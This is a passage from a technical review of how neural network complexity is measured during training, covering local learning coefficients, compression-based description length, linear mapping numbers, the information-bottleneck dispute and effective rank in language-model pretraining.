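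The researchers applied the refined measures to the same kind of two-layer model, which has 16 heads. The heads' curves looked alike early in training and then separated. When an automatic method grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, the groups matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had identified separately. Heads that implement a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, tended to end with low values. Second-layer heads that had memorized a larger number of common token sequences had higher values.

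Two induction heads had nearly identical local learning coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Removing that head hurt predictions mostly in passages with punctuation and other formal structure, as expected from its higher coefficient on code.

The most relevant test for simplification used text generated by a one-layer model, so the text contained only the simple patterns that such a model can learn. From about LM3 onwards, the LLCs measured on this text fell for the first-layer heads that store common sequences and rose for heads in the second layer. Wang and colleagues interpret the fall as the first-layer heads losing information about simple patterns as they took on more complex ones. If so, parts of the model were simplifying with respect to this text while the LLC of the whole model, measured on ordinary text, mostly rose.

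For a large model, sampling only one suspicious component also limits the number of parameters the sampler has to explore. But the result depends on the rest of the network staying fixed, so the refined LLCs of all the components don't have to add up to the LLC of the whole network.

### List sorting, with and without weight decay

Urdshals and Urdshals linked a fall in the LLC to a visible change in a network's circuits. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50 in increasing order. It learned to sort in about a hundred steps, with both heads copying overlapping ranges of numbers. The LLC fell later, as the heads split the numbers so that each handled separate ranges.

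The researchers then removed weight decay. The circuits became noisier and the division less complete, but the LLC still dropped considerably between steps 1,985 and 10,066. The sum of the ranks of the circuits' matrices, which had fallen in the original network, didn't change. This is evidence of simplification without weight decay, but not of simplification at constant loss, because the loss also kept decreasing during those steps.

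When the researchers kept weight decay but removed the normalization layers, rank and the LLC diverged in the opposite direction. The rank fell sharply within the first few hundred steps, while the network sorted correctly only about 20% of the time. The LLC peaked and began to fall much later, when useful structure appeared. In this network, the falling rank indicated that weight decay was preventing learning.

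The division of labour between heads can't fully explain the falling LLC, because the LLC also fell slightly in a network with only one head. When the researchers swapped some neighbouring numbers in the training lists, the LLC didn't fall at all, although the rank did and the network still learned to sort.

The local learning coefficient fell further when the numbers in the training lists were closer together. One head gradually handled fewer numbers, until it only made small corrections to the other head's output. Meanwhile, the loss on lists with ordinary gaps between numbers rose. As in the regression transformer, the network became simpler by specializing in the data it saw most often.

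### Why the usual theory predicts a rise

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian inference, which gives every parameter setting a probability according to how well it fits the data. Gradient training instead follows a single path through parameter space. The theory is still useful because it predicts which of two regions of that space is more probable given the data.

With n examples and an average loss of L, a setting has a weight of exp(−nL). In the region around a minimum w*, most of the weight comes from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. By the definition of the LLC, their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The region's total weight is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w*)) × n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

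F ≈ n L(w*) + λ ln n

Bayesian inference favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 50, while a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 100.

| Number of examples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,461 | 1,821 |
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 10,151 |

The preference switches at about 54,500 examples. The loss term grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the LLC term grows only with log n, so more data favors a lower loss even at a higher LLC. If training behaves similarly, the loss should drop in steps while the LLC rises. A separate theory of deep linear networks predicts that networks learn increasingly complex approximations to the data during training, which is compatible with this pattern.

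The formula also allows the LLC to fall at constant loss, since that lowers F. With a million examples, a fall of 5 in the LLC lowers F by 5 × 13.8, or 69, and makes the simpler region about 10³⁰ times as probable. But this preference is so strong that Bayesian inference would have favoured the simpler region from the beginning, without first passing through the complex one.

Because gradient training moves through parameter space from a starting point, it may reach a complex solution quickly and take much longer to find an equally accurate simple one. The simple solution has lower free energy, but that doesn't determine how long the move takes or whether it will happen. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues describe a full theoretical account of the stages in which the local learning coefficient (LLC) falls as an open problem. Results on weight decay and gradient noise explain some moves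 toward simpler solutions in simple models, but nobody has derived the measured LLC curve of a transformer from them.

### Grokking in quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues explicitly separate the two questions, using the LLC to study which solution is preferable and experiments to measure the timing. Their networks learn modular addition and have one hidden layer, whose units square their input. The main experiment used a modulus of 53, 1,024 hidden units, very weak weight decay and 100 random seeds.

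Averaged over the seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined, while training accuracy stayed essentially unchanged and validation accuracy climbed sharply. The researchers computed the LLC from the training data alone, so it provided information about generalization that training accuracy didn't. These averages are weaker evidence about whether a peak would predict grokking in a single run.

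The trace of the Hessian followed the LLC closely until grokking was over, so up to that point the trace, which takes less compute, would have done as well. Afterwards, with both accuracies at their ceiling, the LLC continued to fall and then levelled off, but the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as further simplification under weight decay, in which the remaining active directions became steeper. Since the curvature rose, the later fall in the LLC isn't easily explained as flattening that showed up in the estimate as degeneracy.

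The paper's formulas support this picture less well than the experiment does. For modulus p and K hidden units, they give the memorizing solution an LLC of at most pK/2 and the generalizing solution an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these come to 27,136 and 80,896, so by these formulas the memorizing solution is simpler. The two values aren't really comparable, because the first treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. A generalizing network that used fewer distinct units would have a lower LLC, but here it would fall below the memorization bound only if it used fewer than about 344 of its 1,024 units. The experiments confirmed that the final LLC grows in proportion to both p and K.

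### A gradual fall in reinforcement learning

The most direct example of the LLC falling while behaviour stays the same comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free-energy formula to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the network's average reward and the best possible one.

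Researchers trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in some training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The network first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. In many runs it eventually learned to go straight to the cheese. Each transition between these strategies brought a sharp drop in regret and a sharp rise in the LLC, as the theory predicts.

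Once the network had learned to go straight to the cheese, however, the LLC declined gradually in every run, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly and inspect the network's behaviour in all of them. This rules out the possibility that the network was improving on untested inputs, which is hard to rule out in a language model.

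The paper's theory concerns the rises and doesn't explain this decline. The researchers say that the way the network represents its policy must have changed, but they don't identify the change. There is no record of the curvature over the same steps, so part of the decline could also reflect lower curvature rather than greater degeneracy. Repeating the estimates with several values of γ would help settle this.

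### Testing for a cause

In all these experiments, the LLC fell at about the same time as something else changed. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and say that establishing a causal link was beyond the scope of their work. The collapse of the normalization weights might have lowered the LLC, or some other change might have caused both the collapse and the drop in the LLC. The loss of accuracy on large inputs could be a consequence of the collapse or a separate result of training longer on typical inputs.

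Branching the regression run at step 40,000 could distinguish these possibilities. One branch would continue normally, and another would freeze the normalization layers' scale factors and the unembedding. If the LLC fell just as far in the second branch, the collapse of those weights would not be the main cause of the drop. If only the second branch stayed accurate on large inputs, the collapse would be the likely reason the first branch did not. A third branch with a lower learning rate would test whether large steps drive the process. All three need the same sampler settings and random seeds, and enough repetitions to tell differences between branches apart from noise in the estimates.

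## Measuring compressibility and information

The LLC and description length both indicate how precisely a network's weights have to be set. To estimate the LLC, researchers perturb the weights at random. To measure description length, they reduce the weights' precision and record how small a file the network fits into.

### Why file size alone fails

The principle of minimum description length scores a model by the bits it takes to send a dataset with the model's help:

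total = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model

A lookup table makes the second term zero for the training answers, but it saves nothing overall because the table takes as many bits as the answers. A short rule that gives the same answers saves nearly all of those bits.

The ideal first term is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute this in general. But a compressed file and its decompressor together output the model, so their combined size is an upper bound.

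Compressing a checkpoint directly gives a very loose upper bound on the meaningful information in it. A weight stored as 0.7314159 may work just as well rounded to 0.7, and the other digits are left over from the random starting values and noisy updates. Random digits don't compress, so if only one bit in 32 matters, halving the meaningful content shrinks the file by less than 2%. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used the compression program bzip2 on the raw weights of networks that grokked. The compressed size hardly changed during training, apart from slight dips around the time of generalization.

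### Compressing up to a loss tolerance

DeMoss and colleagues therefore remove as much detail as the loss allows before they compress:

1. Approximate each weight matrix by its largest singular values, keeping the fewest that add up to a fraction τ of the total. Keeping k of them in a 128 × 512 matrix means storing about 640k numbers instead of 65,536, so this step is skipped unless k is 102 or less.
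2. Round every number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
3. Recompute the loss, and reject this choice of τ and Δ if the loss has changed by ε or more.
4. Otherwise, compress the result with bzip2 and record its size.

A search program tries many values of τ and Δ, and the smallest accepted file is the estimate.

The experiments used small transformers learning four modular arithmetic tasks with a modulus of 113. In regularized networks, the compressed size rose during memorization and fell as the networks generalized. In unregularized networks, which never generalized, it rose and stayed high. The method compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches, or to roughly one bit per weight for weights stored in 32 bits.

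The main regularizer combined weight decay, noise added to the weights on every forward pass, and a penalty on the entropy of the singular values. The noise makes rounding less harmful and the penalty lowers the effective rank. The compression method exploits both properties, so the regularizer's design partly explains why these networks gave the smallest files. The comparison with unregularized networks also can't show that simplification caused generalization, since regularization could have produced both.

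A cruder version of the compression that only rounded the weights gave sizes about twice as large. It still showed the rise and fall in size for the fully regularized networks, but missed it for networks trained with weight decay alone on addition and subtraction. A flat size curve can therefore mean the compression was too weak to detect the change.

The procedure also uses one Δ for the whole network, so the result depends on how the weights are scaled. In the model f(x) = uvx with (u, v) = (10, 0.1), keeping the product within about 1% of its target requires v to be accurate to 0.001 but u only to 0.1. A shared grid must be fine enough for v, so u gets almost 7 more bits than it needs. If weight decay then balances the two weights, the measured size can fall even though the function stays the same.

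DeMoss and colleagues used a generous tolerance of ε = 1 for their main results. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7 nats. If a network starts with a loss near zero, a rise of 1 nat lowers the typical probability of the right answer (its geometric mean) to 37%. The rise and fall in complexity also appeared at other tolerances. A less arbitrary choice, based on minimum description length, is the ε that gives the smallest total description length for the model and its data.

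### What the generalization bound guarantees

Compressed size also appears in a mathematical bound on test error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K(h) + 2 log K(h) + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

R(h) is the expected error rate of a network h on new examples, R̂(h) is its error rate on the training examples, and K(h) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The compressed size of h can replace K(h).

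The bound is useful only if its right-hand side is below 1, since no error rate can exceed 1. For addition, DeMoss and colleagues trained on 20% of the table, or about 2,550 questions, so K would have to be below about 5,100 bits, which means the whole network would have to fit in less than a kilobyte. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the network has roughly 225,000 weights, or 900 kilobytes in 32-bit precision. Compressing it 30 to 40 times leaves 20 to 30 kilobytes, more than 20 times the limit. None of the networks in the study met the requirement, including those that answered every test question correctly.

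The compressed sizes therefore didn't guarantee any level of test accuracy. A network with a smaller error bound than another can still have the higher test error. Even a bound below 1 would apply only to the coarsened network, whose training error may be higher than the original's, and only to new examples drawn in the same way as the training data.

### The link to the LLC

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves that description length depends on degeneracy. Suppose a sender transmits a network and then uses it to encode n examples. If the network's loss is ε above the minimum, encoding the data takes an extra nε nats, so the sender should specify the weights just precisely enough to make ε about 1/n. Specifying them this precisely takes about λ ln n nats, the same as the LLC term in the free-energy formula.

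A less formal version of the argument applies to rounding. A network with d parameters needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to keep the loss within ε. DeMoss and colleagues fitted the same kind of logarithmic curve to their compressed sizes at different tolerances, but did not compare its slope with an LLC.

The researchers tested the connection between compressibility and the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats. Over a large part of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98.

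The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities mostly rose during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gave similar curves. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the researchers fitted the number of values itself.

The estimated LLCs, in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, are also far too small to give realistic description lengths. With an LLC of 500 and a trillion examples, λ log₂ n is about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, which is implausibly small for a language model. The researchers acknowledge that the values are unrealistic and compare them only between checkpoints of the same model. Checkpoints with higher LLCs did generally need finer rounding, which supports the direction of the prediction.

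Results were less clear for other ways of degrading the models. Those from low-rank approximation mostly agreed with the LLC, except late in the training of the largest model. Adding noise of the same size to every weight gave results with a complicated relationship to the LLC, probably because the weights changed size during training. Removing random attention heads gave curves too irregular to use.

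### Counting linear pieces

A network can also be complex because the function it computes has many pieces. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each, so the number of regions is a natural measure of complexity. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) extend this idea to networks with smooth activation functions, which have no sharp boundaries between regions. They call their measure the linear mapping number.

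Computing the linear mapping number starts with moving in a straight line from one example to another and recording the network's outputs at 21 evenly spaced points. If one linear function covers both examples, each output changes linearly along the path. The squared correlation between position and output, averaged over the outputs, is then 1, and it is lower when the outputs curve. Repeating this for every pair of examples gives a matrix of similarities. The linear mapping number is the effective rank of this matrix, computed from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. If the examples form three equal groups, with perfect linearity within each group and none between them, the number is 3.

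Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, combining rearrangements of four objects, and digit-by-digit XOR of two five-digit binary numbers. In all three tasks, the linear mapping number decreased between memorization and generalization, when training accuracy was already 100%. Its relationship to test loss was also closer to linear than the weight norm's.

The useful signal came from the part of the network between the first hidden layer and the output. On the addition task, the measurements for the embedding and the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorization.

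On XOR, the number rose again after generalization, then fell, with turning points near 15 (5 × 3) and 20 (5 × 4). The researchers suggest that the network switched between treating the digit pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) as one case and treating them as two, but they didn't check the circuits. If they are right, a network can become temporarily more complex after it has generalized.

The number describes a function, so it can't capture every kind of simplification. For f(x) = uvx, it is 1 at both (u, v) = (10, 0.1) and (1, 1), because the model is linear at both settings.

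### The information-bottleneck dispute

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a layer with activations T and a network with inputs X, it is

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Without added noise, the input fully determines the activations, so the last term is zero. If each of 4,096 equally likely inputs produces different activations, I(X;T) is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits. If the layer only separates the inputs into two equal groups, it is 1 bit.

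In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) used this quantity to argue that networks simplify after fitting their data. They trained small networks to give a yes-or-no answer for each of 4,096 inputs. The hidden units used the tanh function, which keeps activations between −1 and 1, and they sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins before computing the entropy. The layers gained information about the answer for a few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input over thousands more.

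Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to gradient noise and suggested that it largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. But when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the layers also lost information about the answer during compression, and the researchers blamed compression for most of the overfitting.

#### Activation functions and bins

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper) showed that a single unit can produce the same curve. The unit computes tanh(wx), where x is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With w = 1, its activations spread fairly evenly over the 30 bins, and the measured information is about 4.8 bits. With w = 100, nearly 99% of them fall into the two outermost bins, and the measurement drops to just over 1 bit. Increasing the weight lowers the measurement,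 but the unit loses no information, because tanh is invertible and the exact activation still determines x.

A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so larger weights spread the unit's positive activations over more bins. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the original experiment, the hidden layers showed no compression phase. Two other estimators gave the same contrast between tanh and ReLU.

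Experiments also tested whether gradient noise causes compression and whether compression improves generalization. Networks with tanh units compressed just as much when each update used the whole training set, so gradient noise wasn't necessary. Some of these networks compressed and still overfitted, while linear networks generalized well without compressing.

The original idea held up better for information about irrelevant inputs. In a linear network with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, this information grew at first and then fell, although total information about the input did not fall. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, so there was no separate compression phase.

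#### The replies

During public review of their critics' paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and presented a ReLU network that did compress. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts the exchange and the conflicting studies that followed. For example, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the network's activations and reported compression in networks whose units do not saturate.

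A more basic problem is that the true value of I(X;T) may not change at all. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a noiseless tanh network almost always gives different inputs different activations, so for the 4,096 inputs, I(X;T) is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. When they narrowed the bins, the measured curves approached this constant, so the rises and falls in the earlier studies must have come from the binning.

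They found that the binned value measures clustering, because inputs fall into the same bins when their activations are close together. They also trained networks with a little noise added to each unit, which makes mutual information meaningful. Mutual information fell during training in some of these networks but not others, and in both cases it followed how tightly inputs of the same class clustered. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, concludes from a review of the literature that the reported compression is often geometric.

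Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only 256 values, so they could compute mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment. On the original task, the last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. Binning alone therefore does not explain the original finding, though the finding is not general. On handwritten digits, a ReLU network with a hidden layer of only two units compressed slightly. In wider networks the information stayed at its maximum, so the measure was uninformative.

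The clustering is the main result that still holds, and measures of neural collapse track it more directly and without bins. Mutual information isn't a reliable substitute for these measures, even in noisy networks. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) found that geometric and information compression can be negatively correlated, because information also falls when a layer is very noisy or underfits its data.

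### The two-phase account

De Mello Koch and Ghosh return to the idea of a separate compression phase in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025). They propose that networks first fit their training data quickly and then slowly discard irrelevant detail. If so, the late fall in test error and the decline in I(X;T) should both begin when fitting ends.

The test used two-layer transformers trained for a million steps without weight decay. On modular division, all three events came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and generalization was complete by about step 100,000. On composing permutations of five objects, the late fall in test error and the decline in information both began around step 100,000.

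The paper doesn't explain how mutual information was estimated, which matters a great deal given the earlier dispute. If the transformers gave every input different activations, the true mutual information was constant, and the estimated decline probably reflects clustering. Two tasks are also too few to establish a general pattern. Finally, events that appear to coincide on a logarithmic axis can still be thousands of steps apart.

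De Mello Koch and Ghosh also suggest how the number of linear regions could fall during the second phase. The boundary where a ReLU unit switches on can move out of the range of the inputs, merge with another boundary, or turn so that the two no longer cross. This remains a hypothesis because they did not count regions in their own networks. Liu and colleagues' linear mapping numbers are consistent with it, but their networks were trained with weight decay.

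### Costs and signs of failure

| Measure | Main cost at each checkpoint | Choices that affect the result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed size | One loss evaluation per setting tried, plus compression | ε, compressor, number of settings tried | The trend changes with a longer search or another compressor |
| Values needed per weight | One loss evaluation per rounding level | ε, largest value allowed | The trend changes with ε |
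| Linear mapping number | Outputs at 21 points for every pair of examples | Layer, choice of examples | The number levels off as soon as training accuracy does |
| Binned mutual information | Activations for every example | Bins, activation function | The value stays at its maximum, or the trend changes with the bins |

Compressed size is the most practical of these for a larger network, because the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of pairs of examples. For addition modulo 31, comparing all 961 possible questions would take almost 10 million evaluations. The rounding test also needs much less computation than the LLC. A single LLC estimate for the largest Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor.

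The tolerance ε should match the size of the change under study. A skill that lowers the average loss by 0.005 nats could disappear completely from a network compressed with ε = 0.5, so the compressed size might not reflect it. A very small ε preserves details that have little to do with the skill. Repeating the measurement at several tolerances shows whether a fall in compressed size depends on the choice of ε.

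The compressed size depends on the compressor, because each one exploits only some kinds of pattern. The embedding of a network that adds by rotation consists largely of a few sine and cosine waves, which a short program could generate. Bzip2 mainly exploits repeated sequences, so it would miss most of this structure. An incomplete search for τ and Δ also makes the file larger than necessary. Every checkpoint therefore needs the same compressor and the same number of search steps. A small drop in size is convincing only if it persists when the search is repeated.

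Binned estimates of mutual information can be checked by comparing layers. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, a later layer can't contain more information about the answer than an earlier one. Lorenzen and colleagues used 30 bins for a ReLU network, and their estimates broke this rule.

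## What the measures show in language-model pretraining

The networks in the grokking experiments train on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. In pretraining, a language model usually trains on each text about once, so the loss on each batch is computed on text the model has not yet trained on. The training loss is therefore almost a test loss, and the gap between the two that defines grokking on modular addition can hardly appear.

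The loss rarely stops falling during pretraining, so a "plateau" is usually a slow decline. Researchers judge generalization on benchmarks, which are separate sets of questions about science, mathematics or grammar. When they measure a delay between fitting and generalizing, they are therefore comparing two different tasks, predicting web text and answering questions.

### Syntax in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues followed BERT as it learned syntax. They measured how often an attention head's strongest link joined a word to the word it depends on grammatically, such as a subject to its verb. They tested the model's grammar with BLiMP, a set of pairs of similar sentences, one acceptable and one not, and used the intrinsic dimension of the representations to measure complexity.

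Syntactic attention appeared abruptly as the loss dropped steeply, and BLiMP accuracy rose afterwards. Around the same time, the intrinsic dimension rose and then fell.

The researchers then added a term to the loss that penalized attention between grammatically linked words. Models trained with this penalty throughout did not develop normal grammatical ability. When the penalty was applied only briefly, early in training, the final model was better than one trained without it. BERT's grammatical ability evidently depends on this attention pattern, but the pattern also competes with other useful things the model could learn early in training.

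The intervention changed attention and not complexity, so it can't show that the fall in dimension helped. The loss also dropped steeply when the model began to learn syntax, so this learning wasn't hidden.

### Contraction, expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) conducted the broadest survey of effective dimension during pretraining, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and two models from the newer OLMo 2 family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

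At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and kept one vector per text, the last layer's activations at the last token. The model predicts the next token from this vector, which can draw on the whole text. They computed the effective rank of these vectors and fitted a power law to the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, in which the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to

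i^(−α)

The exponent α is the spectral decay. A larger α means the variance is more concentrated in the leading directions, as this example with four directions shows.

| α | Relative variance in each direction | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06 | 2.43 |

The loss fell almost steadily in these runs, but the effective rank went through three phases.

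| Phase | Effective rank | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction | Falls quickly | The model repeats itself regardless of context |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Predictions follow short word sequences more closely |
| Compression | Falls | Accuracy on trivia questions rises sharply |

The contraction coincides with warm-up at the start of training, when the learning rate climbs to its full value. OLMo 2 7B was still producing repetitive text at step 1,000. It expanded and compressed again late in training, so the compression phase isn't necessarily the last. The phases also appeared in the intermediate layers and persisted when the researchers changed the number of texts, their length or the dataset.

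#### Which abilities go with which phase

Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured how closely a model follows short word sequences by comparing its predictions with those of a lookup method. The method finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the training corpus and predicts from what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the matching stretch was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. The rank correlation between the model's predictions and the lookup method's rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

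Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the match with the lookup method stopped improving, so most of the gain came during compression. The researchers conclude that models learn short-range statistics while they expand and long-range dependencies while they compress. The claim about long-range dependencies is less certain, because a model could also get better at trivia by learning more facts.

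Across checkpoints, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranged from −0.62 to −0.89, depending on the model. But accuracy rose both while effective rank was rising and while it was falling, so the sign of such a correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase.

#### Why the rank falls

The researchers reproduced the three phases in a linear model small enough to analyse, trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. Frequent classes separate first. The representation then expands as the model becomes more confident about those classes. Finally, the rare classes separate, mostly along directions that are already strong.

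The compression occurred only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions because word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is much larger than the layers are wide. When the researchers removed either condition, the effective rank kept growing. It also did not fall when they replaced cross-entropy with squared error.

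Each singular value grows in proportion to its own size, which is part of the explanation. As with decoupled weight decay, this alone doesn't change the effective rank. The strongest directions must also grow at a faster relative rate, which depends on the data.

The small model compresses under plain gradient descent, so it doesn't need weight decay to compress. In the real runs, the learning rate could also affect the effective rank, because Pythia and OLMo 2 both lower it over most of training. Branches that keep the learning rate constant would help separate this effect from other causes.

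#### The weak directions still matter

Li, Agrawal and colleagues also removed directions from the representations and measured accuracy on SciQ, where guessing among four answers gives 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | Without the 10 strongest directions | With only the 10 strongest | With only the 50 strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
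| OLMo 2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

The model needed the many weak directions but not the ten strongest. As in the smaller networks, a falling effective rank does not indicate how many directions could be deleted.

Lower rank isn't always better either. In an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning after pretraining, on problems with checkable answers, lowered the effective rank. After 2,400 steps, the model did better on competition mathematics than at the start of this training with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256.

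### Replications in 2026

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared an ordinary run with three that began with symbolic data, such as formal proofs. In all four runs, the effective rank of the activations rose and then fell, though the timing differed between layers. Each condition had only one full run, but the pattern also appeared with another architecture and dataset.

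The weights of the same models behaved differently from the activations. Cheng and colleagues tracked the attention matrices' stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 22/16, or about 1.4. During training on text, the stable rank dropped sharply at first and then levelled off, with no expansion phase. Someone who measured only the weights would conclude that most of the simplification happened at the start of training, when the activations were still spreading out.

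The model that had trained on formal proofs ended with the lowest effective rank and lost the least accuracy when the researchers deleted weights. With 40% of the weights deleted, its accuracy on a set of basic language tasks fell by 14.4% of its original value, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary model. The other two kinds of symbolic data didn't make models as resistant to pruning. These results hint that low effective rank and robustness to pruning are correlated, but there was only one run of each kind, and training on proofs could have caused both.

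A second study is relevant only to the early phases. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, used the participation ratio to measure how many directions the token representations within one document use. They also measured how far the document's average representation lies from those of other documents. When each layer is plotted by these two measures, the later layers of eight finished models from five families all fall in one small region.

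In Pythia 1.4B, the share of later-layer measurements in that region jumped from almost zero at step 256 to the vast majority at step 512. Song and colleagues compare changes in the number of directions to the early fall and rise in effective rank. They call the jump a phase transition, but with no measurement between the two checkpoints, a gradual change over those 256 steps would look the same. The jump also occurs in the first 0.4% of the run, when the loss is far from flat.

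### Compression measured as information

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, revived the information-bottleneck account of training for large language models. They estimate information as follows:

1. Scale every activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Choose 100 random directions and divide each vector among them, giving most weight to the nearest.
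3. Average these weights over all tokens and compute the entropy, which is high when the vectors point in many directions.
4. Compute the entropy again for vectors that share a label, such as the same input token, and subtract the average of these values from the total.
5. Average the result over all layers.

This gives I(X;Z), which the researchers call complexity, when the labels come from the input, and I(Y;Z), or expressivity, when the labels come from the text that follows. Their optimality score is expressivity divided by complexity, so a model with an expressivity of 0.20 and a complexity of 0.25 would score 0.8. A score of 1 means the representations keep only the information about the input that helps predict the output, although the paper notes that the true limit may be stricter.

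In OLMo 2 7B, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. As the loss began to level off, complexity started to fall while expressivity held steady. The 32-billion-parameter model followed much the same pattern. The 1-billion-parameter model expanded but never compressed properly, and for much of its training it oscillated and moved slowly away from a score of 1. When the labels covered three or four tokens of context instead of one, complexity and expressivity fell together.

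The old objection to binned mutual information also applies here. The estimate mainly measures how tightly activations with the same label cluster, in this case by direction. Conklin and colleagues claim only to compare models on the same texts, not to measure the true entropy.

Their measure and the effective rank disagree about some of the same models:

| Model | Effective rank (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) | Information (Conklin and colleagues) |
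|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Expands, then compresses | Expands, then compresses |
| Pythia 6.9B | Expands, then compresses | Still expanding late in training |
| OLMo 2 1B | Expands, then compresses | Expands, then fails to compress |
| OLMo 2 7B | Expands, then compresses, then repeats | Expands, then compresses |

Conklin and colleagues suggest that Pythia 6.9B was trained too little, on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo 2. That may explain their result, but not why the same model's effective rank had already fallen. Effective rank uses the last token of each text and ignores labels, while the information measure uses every token, discards the vectors' lengths and measures how well their directions separate the labels. The variance of a model's vectors can concentrate in a few directions while its tokens remain just as easy to tell apart.

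Even the effective rank of OLMo 2 1B is less certain than the table suggests. In their fine-tuning experiments, Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe it as rising with longer pretraining.

### Expert pathways in OLMoE

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) asked whether the choice of experts becomes simpler after the model has fitted a text.

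They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and 10,000 training texts from each of four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. For each text and layer, they ranked the experts by routing weight and kept the top ones until their weights added up to 70%. The resulting list, from the first layer to the last, is the text's pathway. The distance between two pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If each expert counts as one symbol, turning 3, 1, 5 into 3, 5 takes one deletion.

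A second measure, pathway consistency, compares the experts that a single text is routed to in neighbouring layers. The formula as printed gives higher values to more erratic pathways, but in the reported results higher values mean more consistent pathways, so the sign must have changed somewhere.

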